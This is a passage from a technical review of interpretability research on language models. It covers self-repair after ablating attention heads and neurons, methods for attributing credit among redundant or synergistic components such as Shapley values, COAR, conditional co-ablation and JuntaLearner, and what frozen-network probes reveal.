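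In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired most. The neuron that repaired most had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons can account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, the top neuron out of 11,008 restored at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons that repair most differ between prompts, and many others change slightly in directions that mostly cancel.

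The mix of responses also varies with depth. In the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied, later attention layers accounted for the larger part of the response when an early layer was ablated. When they ablated layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs that had been suppressing the answer, so the regular compensation at that layer is mostly a reduction in that suppression.

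### Iterative inference

Rushing and Nanda also discuss a broader hypothesis, iterative inference, that would make self-repair unsurprising. It holds that the residual stream carries a draft of the final prediction, and each layer reduces the draft's remaining error. Suppose the stream contains a signal that a name needs copying. The earliest head able to copy the name does so and writes a second signal that the copying is done. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains without the second, so a later head copies the name.

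Some attention heads respond to their own output when it appears in their input. When Rushing and Nanda added a head's output to the same head's input, some heads contributed less, and for head 21.1 of GPT-2 medium, the reduction was proportional to the amount added. They also gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began copying names.

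But other heads contributed *more* when they received their own output, and the hypothesis does not predict which heads will contribute more and which less. It also fits poorly with specialized circuits, such as the one containing the S-inhibition heads, because later layers do not simply repeat those heads' work. Rushing and Nanda regard the hypothesis as speculative, and it probably describes only some heads.

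### Every ablation as a dose

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have one clear explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues argue that it has one. In their account, a later unit's contribution changes in proportion to the signal in an earlier component, whether or not that component is ablated.

Their True/False experiment on four chat models uses pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ only in the asserted fact. Call the one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict the core. Let *m* be the midpoint between a core neuron's activations on the two statements, and let Δ be its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. Setting the neuron to a value *v* then gives a dose of

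λ(*v*) = 2(*m* − *v*)/Δ.

The dose is +1 at the neuron's normal value, −1 at its value on the partner statement, and 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron no longer distinguishes true from false. Any ablation falls somewhere on this scale. If a neuron's activation is 3 on the current statement and 1 on its partner, the midpoint is 2 and zero ablation gives a dose of −2, which reverses the signal and doubles its strength instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives an average dose near 0 over a balanced dataset, but on single pairs the dose reached 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation draws a different dose each time. Ahmad and colleagues therefore attribute some of the apparent noise in self-repair to doses that the researcher never chose, though they did not test this on the earlier studies' data.

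To measure a later unit's contribution at a given dose, they fix the core neurons at that dose and give the unit the value it would have on the partner statement, with the core at the mirror-image dose. The contribution *E* is the resulting drop in the model's preference for the right verdict. This is a total effect, unlike the direct effects in most earlier work on repair. The proposed law for a unit *r* is

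*E*ᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ.

Here ownᵣ is what the unit contributes when the core carries no signal, and γᵣ is the slope. A unit with a positive slope passes the core's signal on and is called a *relay*, while one with a negative slope works against the signal and is called a *counterweight*. For the strongest counterweight in Qwen, the fitted line gives contributions of about −3.0 at a dose of +1, −1.8 at 0 and −0.6 at −1. The unit opposes the right verdict at all three doses, but less as the core's signal weakens, and this drop in opposition would count as repair in an ablation study.

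Of the 81 units, the 52 that shifted toward the right verdict as the core's signal weakened are counterweights, and the 16 that shifted away from it are relays. The test for these shifts checked only whether each slope differed from zero, not whether the response was a straight line. Evidence for a straight line comes from two further doses, +½ and −½, which Ahmad and colleagues measured after fitting and fixing each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1. The lines explained between 65% (in Mistral) and 91% (in Llama) of the variation in these held-out measurements.

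The new doses lie between the old ones, so any smooth curve would have predicted them fairly well. A quadratic curve predicted them better than the straight line did, which means the responses bend slightly. The straight line's typical error was about 9% of a unit's range. Beyond a dose of −1, the responses level off and the law no longer holds.

A unit's slope is also related to the model's weights. The slope tends to be steeper when a core neuron's write direction more closely matches the later unit's read direction (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models). The match does not predict the slope's sign, and it correlates with the unit's contribution in the intact model about as strongly as with the slope.

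Ahmad and colleagues tested the law on the IOI circuit, whose components other researchers had chosen. They varied the dose of name movers 9.6 and 9.9 and measured ten heads in the two layers above them. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, seven times as steep as the next. Backup heads 10.1 and 10.6 showed no reliable response. Head 11.10's response was curved rather than linear, apparently because head 10.7 was absorbing much of the name movers' signal. When the researchers varied the dose of 10.7 together with the name movers, the response of 11.10 became nearly linear.

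### Does ablation recruit a backup or release an opponent?

Removing a component completely cannot settle whether ablation switches on another, dormant component or weakens opposition that was always active. For example, three imaginary later units could each raise the output by 1 when an earlier component loses its signal.

| Later unit | Full signal | Half signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|
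| Switched backup | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Graded backup | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Released opponent | −1 | −½ | 0 |

An ordinary ablation compares only full signal with no signal, and gives a repair of 1 in every case. A switch and a proportional response should differ at intermediate signal levels. A switched backup should stay at its resting value until the signal falls below some level, while the other two should change steadily.

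The available measurements favor a steady change. They include the lines Ahmad and colleagues found and an experiment in which Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in quarter steps, and the backups' importance rose by almost the same amount each time. But both results are averages over prompts. If a head switched on at a different level on each prompt, its average response could also look like a line. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out a component that is unrelated to the signal in normal use and activates only under ablation. Their way of selecting units may also have excluded such components.

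Opponents and graded backups both change steadily, so one has to look at a unit's contribution in the intact model to tell them apart. The negative name movers, the anti-erasure neurons and the strongest verdict units all lower the right answer's score before any ablation, so "release" describes them well. It describes the eight IOI backups less well, because as a group they already contributed directly to the right name, and that contribution roughly tripled after the removal. Ahmad and colleagues would still call most of these heads counterweights, because their definition depends only on the slope.

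The verdict units that change from opposing the right answer to supporting it are not a clear case of recruitment. In the four examples that Ahmad and colleagues feature, one per model, the unit still opposed the right verdict at a dose of 0 and began to support it only after they had partly or fully reversed the core's signal. By then the core was pushing toward the wrong answer, so a unit that works against the core would help the right one.

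The disagreement is therefore partly about words. The weights are fixed, so any later component's *capacity* to respond exists before the ablation. The measurements suggest that the response is usually already active too, because it varies with the signal in the normal range. In the IOI circuit, the name movers' ordinary activity reduces the backups' attention to the right name. Describing the ablation as releasing the backups from that influence fits the same mechanism as describing it as recruiting them to copy the name.

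Either way, the backup heads matter once the name movers are gone. When Gong and colleagues took an incomplete IOI circuit and added the heads their method selected, its measured incompleteness fell from 0.47 to 0.24. An explanation must include these heads if it is meant to predict what happens after damage, but it could omit them if it covered only the intact model.

### Why the normalization estimates differ

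Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling could explain at most 4.5% of the change in a later unit's contribution, far below the 30% that Rushing and Nanda report. That maximum came from a dose of −7. Within the normal range, the share never exceeded 0.6%. They audited one prominent unit in each of three models, using 50 pairs of statements per model.

The two percentages measure different things. Rushing and Nanda divide the growth of everything that remains in the stream by the lost direct effect. The audit measures how much rescaling changed the contribution of a single later unit. On false statements in Gemma, for example, reversing the core's signal enlarged all remaining contributions by 8%. By Rushing and Nanda's formula, that would be about 0.4 logits of repair, or 8% of the original preference of 5.2 logits. The same 8% changes the featured unit's contribution by only −0.06, because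 that unit opposed the verdict and rescaling makes its opposition slightly stronger.

The interventions also differ in how they affect the stream's length. Deleting a component usually shortens the stream, but replacing its signal with the opposite may not. On true statements in Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew longer as the reversal became stronger, so rescaling reduced the remaining contributions. Ahmad and colleagues state that their audit does not carry over to deletion.

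The amount of compensation measured also depends on the output measure. Rescaling multiplies all logits by the same factor, so it changes the gap between two logits in proportion to the gap's size. If the right token's logit is 15 and its rival's is 13, a 2% increase in scale adds 0.30 to the right token's logit but only 0.04 to the gap.

The 4.5% figure therefore doesn't contradict the 30% figure. But the audit shows that rescaling cannot be the whole explanation, because several units in the experiment changed sign, and multiplying by a positive number cannot turn opposition into support.

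### Is dropout the cause?

When Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers, they suggested that dropout had produced them, since training with dropout favors networks with spare units. The hypothesis also explained why a model would be protected against ablation even though it is never ablated in normal use.

Dropout is not necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues observed the Hydra effect in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout or any method that skips layers at random. The Pythia models, which also self-repair, were trained without dropout too.

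Dropout might still strengthen compensation. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia than in GPT-2 small, as we would expect if dropout encouraged it. But Pythia also uses separate matrices for reading tokens in and predicting them, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both, and McDougall and colleagues suspect that sharing the matrix may encourage copy suppression. Training the same model with and without dropout would isolate dropout's effect, but none of these studies did so.

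Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only transformers on intact number sequences. The models could often continue a sequence correctly even when some of its earlier numbers were missing or wrong, so this robustness did not require training on damaged input. Accuracy fell to 50% when 40% of positions were corrupted. After further training on moderately corrupted sequences, it did not fall that far until 90% were corrupted. The result is only suggestive for ablation, because recovering from a bad input is not the same as compensating for a missing head.

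McGrath and colleagues conjecture that compensation may also come from what they call natural dropout. Gradient descent may occasionally break a component during training, and a network with spare capacity would then be harmed less. Copy suppression can be explained without natural dropout, because it already improves predictions in an undamaged model. The same may be true of the backup name movers, since they sometimes copy names on ordinary text.

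## Can averaging over the states of other components give a fairer attribution?

Removing one head at a time from an intact model gives little credit to a head with a good backup or to the backup itself. Several methods therefore also change the states of the other components. Some average a component's effect over many of these states, and others compare its effects in a few chosen ones.

### Shapley values

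Let *v*(*S*) be the model's output when only the components in a set *S* work and the researcher has ablated the others. With *n* components in total, the Shapley value of component *i* is

φᵢ = the sum, over every set *S* that excludes *i*, of [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The second is what *i* adds when those members are already working. The formula therefore gives the average gain from adding *i* when the components are added in random order.

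Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, writes the same value in terms of interactions. In the notation used earlier for cross-interactions, with *X*({*i*}) as the loss from removing *i* alone,

φᵢ = the sum of *X*(*T*)/|*T*| over every set *T* that contains *i*.

The Shapley value splits each interaction equally among the components involved. Components' Shapley values always add up to the loss from removing all of them, and interchangeable components get equal credit. In these two respects, the Shapley value is fairer than a list of single ablations.

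Suppose the three name movers in the IOI circuit count as one player and their eight backups as another. The name movers' Shapley value is 0.64, the average of the loss from removing them with the backups present (0.28) and with the backups gone (1.00). The backups' value is 0.66, the average of the corresponding losses, 0.30 and 1.02. The two values add up to 1.30, the loss from removing both groups, whereas the losses from removing each group alone add up to only 0.58. But the backups' value is slightly higher, even though the name movers' direct contribution in the intact model is more than four times as large. The Shapley value reflects how much the output depends on each group, averaged over both orders of removal, rather than how much each group contributes on an ordinary prompt.

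An exact calculation requires running the model for every subset of components, which is infeasible for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Bouchaffra reduces the computation by comparing heads only within a layer and ignoring interactions among three or more. But the ignored interactions do not look small. In GPT-2's first layer, pairs of heads scored about 5.4 to 6.2, while one triple scored −5.4.

The study is also weak evidence about what heads do, because it scores the variety of their attention patterns rather than the model's output. In BERT, an older language model, nearly every pair of heads scored 6.215, which is the natural logarithm of 500, the number of examples. A pair would get this score if every example produced a different pattern, so the pair scores may reflect the sample size more than any relation between the heads.

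Sampling is the usual alternative. The researcher shuffles the heads, removes them one by one, and credits each head with the drop that follows its removal. One shuffle of 144 heads takes 144 ablated runs and gives one measurement per head, so 1,000 shuffles take 144,000 runs per prompt. Quadrupling the number of shuffles halves the sampling error. Gong and colleagues cite *Neuron Shapley* (2020) as a method that averages single neurons' effects over many sets of removed neurons.

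### COAR

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, estimate the average effects of all components at once. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), analyzes one input at a time:

1. Choose a random set containing a fixed fraction of the components, set their weights to zero, and record the model's output on the input.
2. Repeat this many times with new random sets.
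3. Use linear regression to find a constant *b* and a weight *w*ⱼ for each component, such that *b* plus the weights of the components still working comes as close as possible to the recorded outputs.

The weight *w*ⱼ is the estimated contribution of component *j*, averaged over random states of the other components. Shah and colleagues applied the method to three image classifiers, using the correct class's logit minus the highest logit of any incorrect class as the output.

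| Model | Components | Share ablated in each run | Random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 |
| ViT-B/16 | 82,944 rows of weight matrices | 5% | 200,000 |

Shah and colleagues then used the weights to predict the output under new random ablations. In all three models and at every ablation fraction they tried, COAR's predictions correlated better with the actual outputs than those of four other methods. One was leave-one-out, which ablates each component separately in the intact model and which they compare to activation patching. Effects measured in the intact network therefore predicted the output less well than COAR's weights did when many components were missing.

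Shah and colleagues say there was no prior reason to expect a simple sum to work for networks full of interactions. It may work partly because the ablated sets are random. When each run ablates 5% of the components, any particular pair is ablated together in only about 0.25% of runs, or some 500 out of 200,000, so an interaction between two components has little influence on either the fit or the test. COAR could therefore predict random ablations well and still be wrong about the effect of removing a component together with its backup.

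The regression also determines only the differences between weights. Every run ablates the same number of components, so adding a constant to all the weights and lowering *b* to match would not change any prediction. A weight of zero therefore need not mean that a component does nothing.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues compare just two states of the rest. Their method, conditional co-ablation, looks for components that become more important after the researcher removes a chosen *primary set* *S*:

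1. Run the intact model.
2. Ablate each candidate *u* by itself and record the change in the logits, δz_u.
3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits.
4. With the primary set still ablated, ablate each candidate as well and record the further change, δz_{u|S}.
5. Rank the candidates by how much the size of their effect has grown:

score(*u*) = size of δz_{u|S} − size of δz_u.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over prompts, with each token weighted by the probability the intact model gives it. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero, since it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Scoring 141 candidate heads takes 283 runs in addition to the intact one, and no gradients. Gong and colleagues report that scoring the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU with 48 prompts.

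They tested the method on GPT-2 small. The three name movers were the primary set, and the eight documented backups were the heads to find. The results below are ROC-AUC scores, which give the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. Random ranking scores 0.5.

| Ranking | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best attribution score from the intact model (gradient-based) | 0.665 |
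| Effect of ablating each head after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect when the name movers go | 0.941 |
| Growth in effect when matched sets of other heads go | 0.40 |

The subtraction accounts for much of the improvement. A head that matters equally in both states ranks high in the damaged model alone, but its growth is zero. For the last row, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in output. Removing these sets did not expose the backups, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is damaged.

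The 0.665 figure understates how well backups can be identified from the intact model. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output correlates with that of the name movers reaches a ROC-AUC of 0.93 without removing anything. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly silent backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model, but the proof covers only scores that consider each component separately, and the real backups are not silent. Still, only four of the eight backups are among the method's top eight heads, so even a high ROC-AUC doesn't give a clean list of backups.

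The researcher must know the primary set before using the method. Using the S-inhibition heads as that set lowers the score to 0.69, and using the induction heads lowers it to 0.36. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers gives 0.74. An incomplete set does less harm, since a single name mover still gives a score of 0.94. Gong and colleagues treat finding the primary set as a separate problem.

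The evidence is weaker for components other than the documented backups. Twelve further tests on GPT-2 small, covering four kinds of primary set, compared the scores with the damage from freezing each candidate after the primary set was removed. The correlation was positive in 11 tests but averaged only 0.12.

### Pinning later components

A researcher can also prevent compensation by not letting later components respond. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, combine this with averaging over sets. In each measurement, they divide the network into three parts:

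- the *mediators*, a set *M* of heads that take their corrupted values in a clean run;
- the *witnesses*, a set *W* of later heads that they pin at their clean values;
- everything else, which recomputes as usual.

The score for one draw is the output lost:

effect = *Y*(*M* clean, *W* clean) − *Y*(*M* corrupted, *W* clean).

The *witness-integrated set effect* is the average of this quantity over random draws of *M* and *W*. If a draw has no witnesses, it gives the ordinary effect of noising a set of heads. If every later head is pinned, the result is close to the direct effect that Wang and colleagues measured by path patching. The average therefore mixes measurements that range from total effects to nearly direct ones.

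In the IOI circuit, averaging over witnesses reverses the ranking of the name movers and the backups. Under ordinary noising, the name movers score 0.14 and the backups 0.74. After averaging, the name movers score 1.16 and the backups 0.60. Vaidyanathan and colleagues regard the new order as the intuitive one, and it matches the roles the heads play on an ordinary prompt. The original 0.14 is still valid as a measure of the name movers' total effect.

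### JuntaLearner

Averaging over enough sets and witnesses is too slow for a large model, so *Slaying the Hydra* introduces JuntaLearner to learn which sets are worth testing. The program gives each head an adjustable score. At every step, it adds random noise to the scores, takes the *k* highest-scoring heads as a set, and corrupts that set in a clean run. It then adjusts the scores so that sets whose corruption does more damage are more likely to be chosen. The set size *k* falls during training, in GPT-2 small from 20 to 10, 6, 3 and finally 1. Large sets can include both a component and its backup, and smaller sets then help to distinguish between the members. The final ranking is based on the adjustments accumulated over training.

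The distribution of sets changes as the scores change, so the ranking does not estimate a marginal effect under a single stated distribution. Vaidyanathan and colleagues say that JuntaLearner never estimates the witness-integrated effect itself.

They tested it on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have 144, 448 and 1,024 heads. The five tasks included IOI, subject–verb agreement and two-digit addition. They scored each ranking in three ways. *Kill* is the damage from corrupting the top-ranked heads, as a share of the damage from corrupting all heads. *Faithfulness* is the performance that remains when only the top-ranked heads stay clean. *Net* is kill minus the average damage to other tasks. Each figure below is an average over the 15 combinations of model and task and over circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits.

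| Ranking | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact noising of one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Attribution patching | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is almost tied with noising one head at a time. Its larger lead in the top row comes partly from choosing the settings by the same scores the table reports. JuntaLearner does better on Llama-3.1-8B, where it beat the other attribution methods on all three measures when averaged over tasks. It was also faster on that model, taking 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task versus 97 for exact noising, but it was two to eight times slower on the two smaller models.

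Testing sets of heads seems to help the learner more than pinning does. In a statistical model that Vaidyanathan and colleagues fitted to their runs, training with shrinking sets beat training on single heads for all three language models. The default settings pin no witnesses. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama, while in Qwen3 it improved the net score and lowered the other two. These results fit the design of the tests, which let the remaining heads respond, so a ranking that ignores compensation is at a disadvantage when compensation affects the result.

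### Separating redundancy from synergy

A single average gives the same credit to duplicates and to parts that need each other, as the maximum and the product showed. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, therefore report three numbers for each component. They measure how much the component improves the output in every possible state of the others and use three of the results: the smallest gain, the largest gain, and the *solo gain*, which is the improvement when all the others are ablated. They define

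unique = smallest gain

redundant = solo gain − smallest gain

synergistic = largest gain − solo gain.

Component *a* in the earlier example has a redundant score of 1 under the maximum, a synergistic score of 1 under the product, and a unique score of ½ under the average. In each case, its other two scores are 0.

Applying this to ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small meant testing all 1,024 subsets with mean ablation, which took about 21 minutes on one CPU. The table shows the gains for five of these heads, measured in logit difference.

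| Head | Role | Solo gain | Unique | Redundant | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.467 | 0.320 | 0.147 | 1.348 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.369 | 0.222 | 0.148 | 1.139 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.235 | −0.245 | 0.010 | 1.018 |
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.052 | −0.271 | 0.219 | 0.586 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 0.153 | −1.214 | 1.368 | 0.038 |

Head 10.0 makes the output worse without the other nine heads, but in its best context it adds 0.783 to the logit difference. One would expect this of a name mover, which needs a signal about which name to avoid. Head 9.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.214 in its worst context. Aghilar and colleagues take this as a sign that 9.6 is a backup, although Wang and colleagues class it as one of the three main name movers. The backup reading does fit the finding that corrupting 9.6 in a clean run slightly raises the logit difference.

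The paper also concludes that patching one head at a time misses heads such as 9.9 and 10.0, because their solo gains are small or negative. A solo gain comes from restoring one head while the other nine are missing, so this conclusion does not apply to the usual ablation, which removes one head while the others work.

For pairs of heads, Aghilar and colleagues record the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found in any context. The induction head and the S-inhibition heads are almost purely synergistic, with average scores of 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. The duplicate token head and the induction head are purely redundant, with 0 for synergy and 0.226 for redundancy. Both results fit the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. The result for pairs of name movers is less clear, because the paper describes them as mainly redundant but reports more synergy (0.272)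 than redundancy (0.165).

Pair scores that combine redundancy and synergy into one signed number can fail completely. Aghilar and colleagues prove this for a function of three binary inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Any two inputs give no information about the output without the third. Some standard pair scores are zero for every pair in this function, and others spread the three-way effect over the pairs as values of ¼ or −¼. The three-part score correctly identifies each input as purely synergistic, but it does not show whether an input must be combined with one other input or two.

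### Objections to averaging

The average effect depends on the distribution chosen for the other components' states. If each component is missing independently with probability α, the average effect of *a* is α under the maximum and 1 − α under the product. When α is 50%, both effects are ½, as with the Shapley value, but when α is 5%, they are 0.05 and 0.95. COAR removes only 5% to 10% of components at a time, so it would still assign little credit to a component with one perfect backup.

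Attributions also depend on which components can be removed. When Aghilar and colleagues extended their analysis from 10 heads to 26, the solo gain of head 8.6 fell from 0.467 to 0.017. The average redundancy among the four S-inhibition heads rose from 0.039 to 0.158, slightly more than their synergy.

Aghilar and colleagues answer a similar objection about replacement values by treating the choice of values as part of the quantity's definition, so researchers should state it and test alternatives. When they changed the values in small artificial tasks, redundancy changed by a median of about 10% and synergy by 5%. The same answer applies to the choice of states for the other components. A single ablation also depends on such a choice, because it gives all the weight to the state in which the other components are intact. For a deployed model, though, that choice is not arbitrary, because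 the model runs in that state.

Averages also include states that no ordinary prompt produces. With 144 heads in random order, half the weight in a head's Shapley value falls on states in which at least 72 of the other heads are missing. The unnatural activations discussed earlier become a greater concern as more heads are removed. The three-part scores are especially vulnerable to them, because the largest and smallest gains can each depend on one strange state out of hundreds.

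Shah and colleagues accept that ablation shifts activations out of their normal range, and they explicitly aim to predict the effect of that shift. This works well for someone who plans to prune or edit the model, because those changes create the same damaged states, but it doesn't help explain how the unaltered model produced an answer. Conditional co-ablation reduces the problem by using only two states of the rest of the network, and COAR reduces it by removing only a small fraction of the components at a time.

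A single average can still hide opposite structures. Reporting redundancy and synergy separately solves this for small groups of components, but the compute needed for an exact calculation doubles with each component added. Sampling is a poor substitute when the score is a minimum or maximum. In the 26-head analysis, the smallest gain found for head 9.6 was −1.061. The ten-head analysis had already found −1.214, and the larger analysis covers all the same states, so its minimum should have been at least that low. Sampling probably missed the worst state.

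### Which score suits which question

| Question | Suitable score |
|---|---|
| What would the deployed model lose if this component failed? | Total effect of ablating it with the rest intact |
| What does the component supply before later heads respond? | Direct effect, or an effect with later heads pinned |
| How should several components share the credit for a joint effect? | Shapley value |
| What happens if random components go missing at a given rate? | COAR, fitted at that rate |
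| Which components take over when a known one fails? | Conditional co-ablation |
| Which small set of heads disables a behavior? | JuntaLearner, or exact noising in a small model |
| Do two components duplicate or depend on each other? | Redundancy and synergy scores |

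## What does a probe on a frozen network reveal about a component?

Probing leaves the network unchanged, whereas ablation and patching change it and measure its output. The researcher freezes the weights, runs the model on many inputs labeled with a property, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true, and records a component's activation on each. They then train a small classifier, the probe, to predict the label from the activation. Researchers treat the probe's accuracy on new inputs as a measure of how much information the component carries about the label.

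The activation that a probe reads depends on the input and the weights of earlier layers, so the probe's result is conditional on those layers staying as they are. Deleting every layer after the component would not change the probe's accuracy, so that accuracy can't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds.

Many researchers probe the residual stream instead of one component's output. A probe there tests all the earlier components together, so its result doesn't show what any one of them contributes.

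A probe can also score well for reasons unrelated to what the network has learned. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can memorize which words go with which labels. Control tasks check for this by giving each word a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorizing. Garg (2026) adds in *How High Is 0.6?* that probes can be accurate even on networks with random weights.

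### Information alone and information added

The information a component carries about a label by itself can differ completely from the information it adds to the other components. Suppose the label is a fair coin flip, so we start with 1 bit of uncertainty about it. The information component A carries alone is how much this uncertainty drops when we learn A. The information A adds to component B is how much the uncertainty drops when we learn A after we already know B.

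If A and B both hold the label, knowing either one removes the whole bit of uncertainty about it, and the other adds nothing. Suppose instead that A and B are independent coin flips and the label is their XOR, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Knowing A alone leaves the label at 50–50, but if we already know B, learning A determines the label.

| | Both hold the label | Label is the XOR |
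|---|---|---|
| A alone | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| A added to B | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| A and B together | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Adding up separate probes of the two components would give 2 bits in the duplicate case and none in the XOR case, though the pair holds 1 bit in both. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) describes a way to split the joint information into redundant, synergistic and unique parts. The duplicates have 1 bit of redundancy and the XOR pair has 1 bit of synergy. Each component carries its unique information and the redundant information on its own, and adds its unique information and the synergistic information when the other component is already known.

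*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) applied a related decomposition to pairs of attention heads. Synergy dominated in the middle layers and redundancy in the early and late ones. According to *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), ablating the synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more. But the method tracks only the size of each head's output from token to token, so it doesn't show what the heads represent.

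### Conditional probing

*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to use probes to measure the information a representation adds to a baseline. Researchers had often subtracted the probe score of a simple baseline, such as the word's initial embedding, from the probe score of the representation. Suppose a component records a word's part of speech only when the word itself leaves it ambiguous. Few words are ambiguous, so the component scores below the baseline, even though it supplies the information the baseline lacks.

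Conditional probing trains one probe on the baseline *B* and the representation *R* side by side, and another on *B* with zeros in place of *R*. The difference between their scores is what *R* adds. To define this exactly, choose a family *V* of allowed probes, such as all linear ones. Let *H*_V(*Y* | *R*) be the lowest average value of −log(probability given to the right label) that any probe in the family can reach by reading *R*. The usable information that *R* adds about the label *Y* is then

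*I*_V(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = *H*_V(*Y* | *B*) − *H*_V(*Y* | *B*, *R*).

Restricting the probe to a family matters because an unlimited probe could break any encryption. It could extract as much information about a document's topic from the encrypted version as from the readable text, so its results would not show whether a network had made information easier to read.

The choice of probe family can also hide information. In the XOR example, the best linear probe by this measure gives each label a probability of 50%, even when it reads both bits. The usable information that A adds is therefore 0 for linear probes, while a small nonlinear probe would find the full bit.

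Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to two older language models, ELMo and RoBERTa, with word embeddings as the baseline. Subtracting the baseline's score from each layer's score had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in later layers. Conditional probing showed that later layers mostly lost information the embedding already contained, while the information the network had added persisted into much deeper layers. In ELMo, the subtracted score fell from 0.20 to 0.16 bits between the two layers after the embedding, but the conditional score fell only from 0.22 to 0.20. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the trend across layers.

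The baseline *B* can hold the activations of other components instead of an embedding. The formula then gives what one component adds to them, for the chosen kind of probe.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) tests how much a model's internal activations help detect its wrong answers beyond what its visible output provides. The researchers trained detectors on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for two tasks, recalling identifiers from cybersecurity catalogs and answering multiple-choice questions. Detectors that used only activations performed better on the recall task than on the multiple-choice task. But adding activations to a detector that already used the prompt, the answer and the token probabilities raised ROC-AUC on the recall task by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama, compared with 0.0289 and 0.0596 on the multiple-choice task. There was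 little room for improvement on the recall task because the identifier alone was enough for a score of 0.98 with Qwen.

Garg's method accounts for this limit by placing each probe score between a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input could predict. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies and then tested them on a different kind of data. The information that the activations added, measured as a share of variance explained, fell from 0.58 to 0.31. The amount available to add also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the network still captured about 95% of it, and the lower score alone would have wrongly suggested a damaged representation. Garg also rechecked four well-known claims that language models represent geography, the state of an Othello board, truth, and users' demographics. Some held up, but the input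 text alone largely explained others.

### Amnesic probing

None of these scores shows whether the model uses what a probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by erasing a property from BERT's activations and measuring how well the model could still predict words:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the final layer's activations.
2. Remove the directions in activation space that the probe relied on.
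3. Repeat with new probes until none does better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the word-prediction step.

The control was to remove the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted about 94% of words correctly, which is high because each word was visible in the input.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
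|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of phrase | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes identified phrase boundaries far more accurately than guessing, which would be right about 59% of the time, but erasing the boundary information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relation to the damage caused by removing the property.

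This result also depends on the test conditions. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, slightly more than random removal did. Later layers could also recover an erased property. After the researchers removed part-of-speech information (12 classes) from any one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. The method removes only what a linear probe can read, so later layers may have rebuilt the property from what remained.

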